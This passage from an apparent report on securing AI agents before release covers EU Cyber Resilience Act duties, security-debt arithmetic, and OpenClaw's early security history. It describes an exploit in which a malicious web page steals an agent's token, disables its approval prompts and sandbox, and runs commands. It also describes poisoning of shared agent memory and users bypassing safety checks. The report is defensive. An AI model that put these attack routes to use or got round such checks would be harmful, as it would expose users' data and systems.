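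The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software made available on the EU market that connect directly or indirectly to a device or network. According to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law also covers separately marketed components and some remote data processing. A company that sells an agent as an app is therefore very likely within its scope. The booking developer probably isn't, because they use the assistant in their own business and don't supply it to anyone. That could change if they started selling it to guesthouses.

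A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning after learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and 72 hours to send a full notification. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) puts the final report deadline at 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or one month for an incident. A team can hardly meet the first deadline if nobody reads alerts at weekends, so a company that sells an agent should add a reporting drill to its release gate.

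The reporting duty applies to older products too, even after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the Act's other duties generally apply to a product on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A substantial modification, which works like a legal trigger for re-testing, is a change that affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Adding a tool that lets an agent make payments might qualify, but correcting a spelling mistake would not. The European Commission published guidance on such questions on 27 July, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that it is non-binding.

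### Matching the effort to the risk

The amount of security work before release should depend more on how much harm the agent could cause than on the size of the team. At an error rate of 0.1%, an assistant that answers 50 emails a day makes about 18 mistakes a year. At the same rate, a bank's agent that handles 100,000 messages a day makes 100 mistakes a day, and some of them may involve moving money.

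For a low-risk agent, a two-person team should at least do the following:

- draw a one-page map and list the three worst harms
- remove the shell, the live database password and every unused add-on, and pin the rest
- limit each session to one customer
- meet the legal duties that apply and run a small planted-record test
- have the person who did not build the agent attack it for a day
- try the stop control and time a restore
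- give customers an address that reaches a person
- write a one-page release decision that either person can refuse

A team without time for this can limit the agent to writing drafts, which still saves work. The team must also block the channels through which the agent could send data out, because even an agent that only reads can leak data.

A bank or hospital should add a security team that does not report to the product's manager and can block the release. It also needs an outside penetration test, staff to handle alerts at any hour, and drills for responding to a compromised agent. The agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with powerful privileges. If the EU's rights assessment will apply, the organisation should prepare it during design.

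The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. An agent that reads patients' records or approves payments goes beyond that advice, so a senior executive should be accountable for the risk and record why the benefit justifies it. A two-person company that sells such an agent to hospitals needs to check it as thoroughly as a hospital would, and may have to pay outsiders to do the checks it cannot do itself.

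## What happens when checks are skipped to ship sooner

A team can save weeks by skipping checks before a launch, and the product may seem to work well on its first day, but it still has the weaknesses that the checks would have found. These form part of the product's security debt, the known or undiscovered weaknesses left in a released system that will require work or cause harm later. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025) notes that the concept is not well defined, and that a company can inherit such debt from open-source code it did not write. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that libraries the product no longer needs can add to the debt, because developers often forget to update them.

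### How weaknesses accumulate

Security debt grows when people find weaknesses faster than developers can fix them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 OpenClaw security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in the last 12 days of February, while the developers were still merging patches for the first group.

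Developers often repeat old mistakes in new features. OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging platforms, and each connector has its own check on who may give the agent orders. Suwansathit and colleagues link the 119 advisories about this part of the system to the recurring mistake of identifying senders by details that can change on the messaging platform. The developers therefore had to correct the same mistake in many places. Each new connection also multiplies the possible attack paths, as the booking assistant's path count showed.

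Other systems may come to trust the agent. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) describes how a compromised agent could change other agents' behaviour by putting false information into memory they share. Ordinary software can have the same problem. If the booking platform's accounting program starts importing the assistant's refund records without checking them, a flaw in the assistant can also make the accounts wrong.

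Permissions are hard to withdraw once people rely on them. Suppose the developer launches the assistant with access to the shell and the full database password, and plans to remove both after launch. Six months later, the assistant also produces the weekly sales report and deploys changes to the website, and both jobs need the shell. Before launch, the developer could have removed shell access without breaking anything in daily use. Now they have to replace two working features first, so they are likely to delay the removal again.

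### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose each release of a product introduces 12 new weaknesses and fixes 9. After ten releases, the number still open is

(12 − 9) × 10 = 30

If each has a 1.4% chance of exploitation, independently of the others, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.014)^30 ≈ 34%

The 1.4% comes from the security firm VulnCheck, whose figures appear in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). It is the share of published flaws, across all kinds of software, that attackers exploit. Attackers may never notice an unpublished weakness in an obscure product, but they have more reason to look for one in a popular agent with access to people's email and passwords.

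Like the earlier calculations, this one assumes that each weakness is exploited independently of the others. If attackers exploited either all 30 weaknesses or none, the chance would be only 1.4%. Weaknesses can also be more dangerous together than separately. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three OpenClaw flaws, each of moderate or high severity, that an attacker could combine to run commands on the host computer without logging in.

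The backlog grows by the difference between the number of weaknesses added and the number fixed per release, so a modest improvement in either has a large effect. If better checks before release cut new weaknesses from 12 to 10 per release, only 10 would be open after ten releases, and the chance of exploitation would be 13%. With no improvement, 60 would be open after 20 releases, and the chance would be 57%.

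A real team can't do this calculation exactly, because it doesn't know how many weaknesses it has added. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two standard code scanners on 217 published OpenClaw flaws. One found 21.7% of them and the other 13.8%. With new rules written for agents, the scanners found 66.8% and 75.1%, but on live code these rules raised so many false alarms that people would have to review the results. A team that relied on a standard scan before release could therefore think it had added few weaknesses when the scan had missed most of them.

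### OpenClaw's first months

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. According to Beardslee's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), it became hugely popular in late January and changed its name twice within days, after a trademark complaint from Anthropic. By 2 February, more than 145,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is roughly like bookmarking it. Two weeks later, more than 200,000 had.

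People also installed OpenClaw at work without approval. Beardslee cites the security firms Noma Security, which found this at 53% of its business customers, and Token Security, which found it at 22%. Those customers may not be typical. According to Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Steinberger called OpenClaw a hobby project and warned that "most non-techies should not install this".

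Accounts of OpenClaw's default settings conflict. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* says OpenClaw accepted connections only from the user's own computer. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) says it accepted them on every network connection, including public ones. An unofficial code review, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), offers a plausible explanation: the ordinary installation was local, but the set-up for Docker, a tool that runs software in containers, was open to the network.

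Users often bypassed even the safer default for convenience. Cruz describes users who put their assistant on a rented server and opened it to the internet so they could reach it from anywhere. When OpenClaw refused the connection as insecure, they commonly switched off the check or placed another program in front of OpenClaw that made every connection look local. OpenClaw normally still required a password or token, but it could be as short as a single letter. Versions from before the second name change could run with no password at all.

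On 1 February, depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) described a serious flaw in the OpenClaw agent. If a user visited a malicious web page, the attacker could obtain the token that controlled the agent, switch off its approval prompts and sandbox, and run commands on the user's computer. According to GitLab's advisory database, even installations that accepted only local connections were vulnerable, because the user's own browser made the outgoing connection.

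OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, before depthfirst published the details. Someone else had reported it independently, so an attacker could have found it too. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, dated 4 February 2026, reported no confirmed widespread exploitation.

### Counting the exposed installations

Several firms counted the OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet could reach, and most of their figures lie between about 21,000 and 135,000. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact number. Constantinescu reports the highest count, also from SecurityScorecard. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That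 February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a later figure from Censys' data. The security firm Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reports the lowest count.

| Original source | Date in 2026 | Method | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Search for the control panel's page title | 21,639 |
| Hunt.io, in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Published 3 February | Search for the page title | About 17,500 |
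| Bitsight, in Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Daily scans of the default port, counting each installation once | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February | Search for known icons, certificates and domain names | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu | Reported 12 February | The firm's continuing scans | More than 135,000 |
| Censys data, in CyberDesserts | 31 March | Search for signs of the software on four ports | 63,070 |

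Some of the differences come from how each company counted installations. Bitsight scanned only the default port (a numbered entry point for network connections), while Hunt.io found more than half of its installations on other ports. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, so counting addresses would have given a lower total.

CyberDesserts treats the change from 135,000 to 63,070 as a fall of about 53%. A large fall is plausible after so much publicity, but its size is uncertain because the two figures come from different firms. CyberDesserts also points out that closing the port removes an agent from the count without changing what the agent is allowed to do.

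Censys found that most of the reachable installations still required a token for access. But Beardslee reports that 78% of the exposed installations in SecurityScorecard's data still carried one of the two older names and predated the January fixes. Their owners had not installed the patch for CVE-2026-25253, although it was available.

Repairs continued through the spring, while ClawHub was also dealing with malicious skills. CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) lists two flaws rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, which the developers fixed in late February and March. Other releases required authentication in the browser and stopped storing credentials as plain text. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, versions from the end of March also ran commands in a sandbox by default if the computer had the necessary software. By then,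 OpenClaw had been public for at least four months.

### Moltbook's database

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other, opened on 27 January. CyberDesserts reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz found a misconfigured Moltbook database that exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents.

People who had set up OpenClaw carefully on their own computers could still lose data this way, because their agents had accounts on a less secure service. A simple test before launch, like the one where the booking developer requested Ben's booking from Ana's session, would probably have revealed the mistake.

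### Evidence on testing, speed and fixing capacity

OpenClaw began as one person's project, but larger developers also publish little about their checks. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 widely used agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the model inside it, while developers had published capability benchmark results for nine.

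A company that discloses no tests may still have run them. An outside company ran a penetration test on HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries in the Index, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The Index therefore shows how little customers can verify, which is itself a problem when they are deciding how much access to give an agent.

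Some evidence links speed to missed weaknesses. Eykholt and colleagues, who ran the penetration tests at IBM, suggest that rapid development may leave risks undetected before release. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw* reports more than 1,000 code changes a month and an average of three to five new security issues per release over three months. Many of the issues, according to the paper, were in AI-generated code that had passed automated tests, but it doesn't cite the audit behind these figures. None of this evidence separates the effect of deadlines from that of inexperience or understaffing.

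Fixing flaws after release also takes capacity that developers may not have. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in software. In November, a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, or about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That share may rise because maintainers need time to respond, but a team that postpones security work until after launch could soon face a similar backlog.

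### The case for shipping early

Real use exposes flaws that laboratory testing misses. After OpenClaw became popular, a growing group of outside researchers examined it, far more than Steinberger could have hired for a free hobby project. Between February and April, they found flaws in three parts of the system that previously had none on record. If Steinberger had kept OpenClaw private for another six months, many of these flaws might have remained.

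Delaying a release also has drawbacks. While the booking developer runs more tests, customers wait until morning for answers that the assistant could give in a minute, and some may move to a competitor. Developers can also patch flaws quickly, as the fix for CVE-2026-25253 shows. And if attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, a team that fixes everything before launch will spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody would have exploited.

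Attackers start work on the first day. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot (a decoy installation that records attacks) who saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers ignored the AI model and targeted weaknesses in the software around it.

The person who gains from an early launch is often not the one who suffers if it goes wrong. Suppose an AI assistant would save its developer ten hours a week, and the remaining checks need 20 hours of work spread over four weeks. By waiting, the developer loses 60 hours, including the 40 the assistant would have saved. If skipping the checks raises the chance of a data leak by 10 percentage points, and a leak would take the developer 300 hours to deal with, the expected loss from skipping them is only 30 hours, so the developer is better off launching now. But if 2,000 customers each had to spend half an hour changing passwords and checking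 for fraud, a leak would take up another 1,000 hours. Counting their time raises the expected loss to 130 hours, which makes waiting the better choice.

A staged release like the booking assistant's offers many of the benefits of shipping early at much lower risk, since the assistant handles real customers' odd requests while it can only write drafts. Stages would have been harder to arrange for OpenClaw, because its users decide what to connect it to.

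### Do late fixes cost 100 times more?

A team should not assume as a general rule that a flaw costs 100 times more to fix after release than during design, although this is a common argument for early checks. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, say the ratio is often 100 to 1, but closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to fix problems later.

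Both works predate today's AI agents. A comparison of developers' effort also leaves out users' effort. Suppose a fix takes the developers 10 hours, and 20,000 users each spend five minutes installing it. The users spend about 1,670 hours in total, or 167 times as long as the developers. The ratio is high because there are so many installations. The booking assistant has only one, so the developer could correct a small mistake in its code with about the same effort before or after launch.

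Some design decisions become hard to reverse, such as giving the agent a shell or letting one model both plan and read customers' email. A team with little time should therefore settle the agent's permissions and basic structure before launch, and can leave small, easily corrected faults for later.

### What a patch can and cannot repair

The cost of the fix also matters less than whether a fix can undo the harm at all:

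| Problem found after release | Possible repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the code | Release a patch | Installations whose owners don't update |
| An unsafe default | Change it in the next version | Existing users who keep the old setting |
| A stolen token or password | Cancel it and issue a new one | Anything the thief copied or changed while it worked |
| Wrongly cancelled bookings | Restore the records and contact the customers | Missed trips and rooms that guesthouses have resold |
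| A false note in the agent's memory | Delete the note | Decisions that the agent based on it |
| Leaked messages or health details | None that recalls the data | Copies that the platform cannot find or delete |

A patch for CVE-2026-25253 closes the flaw, but it doesn't cancel a token that an attacker has already taken. The University of Toronto therefore advised users of vulnerable versions who had visited untrusted sites to update and to replace their tokens and other credentials.

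The owner of an AI agent can replace a stolen key in minutes but cannot make stolen personal information private again. Beardslee reports that on 13 February the security firm Hudson Rock detected malware that had stolen a user's OpenClaw configuration files. Hudson Rock also warned about the theft of an agent's memory files, which can hold a detailed record of its owner's habits and conversations. Moltbook likewise could issue new tokens but could not undo the exposure of its users' messages.

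If the booking developer has to postpone some checks, the ones that prevent irreversible harm should not be among them. These include the limit of one customer per session, the restrictions on where the assistant can send data, and the tests with planted records. The developer can correct clumsy wording or slow replies after launch, as long as the assistant cannot leak customers' data.
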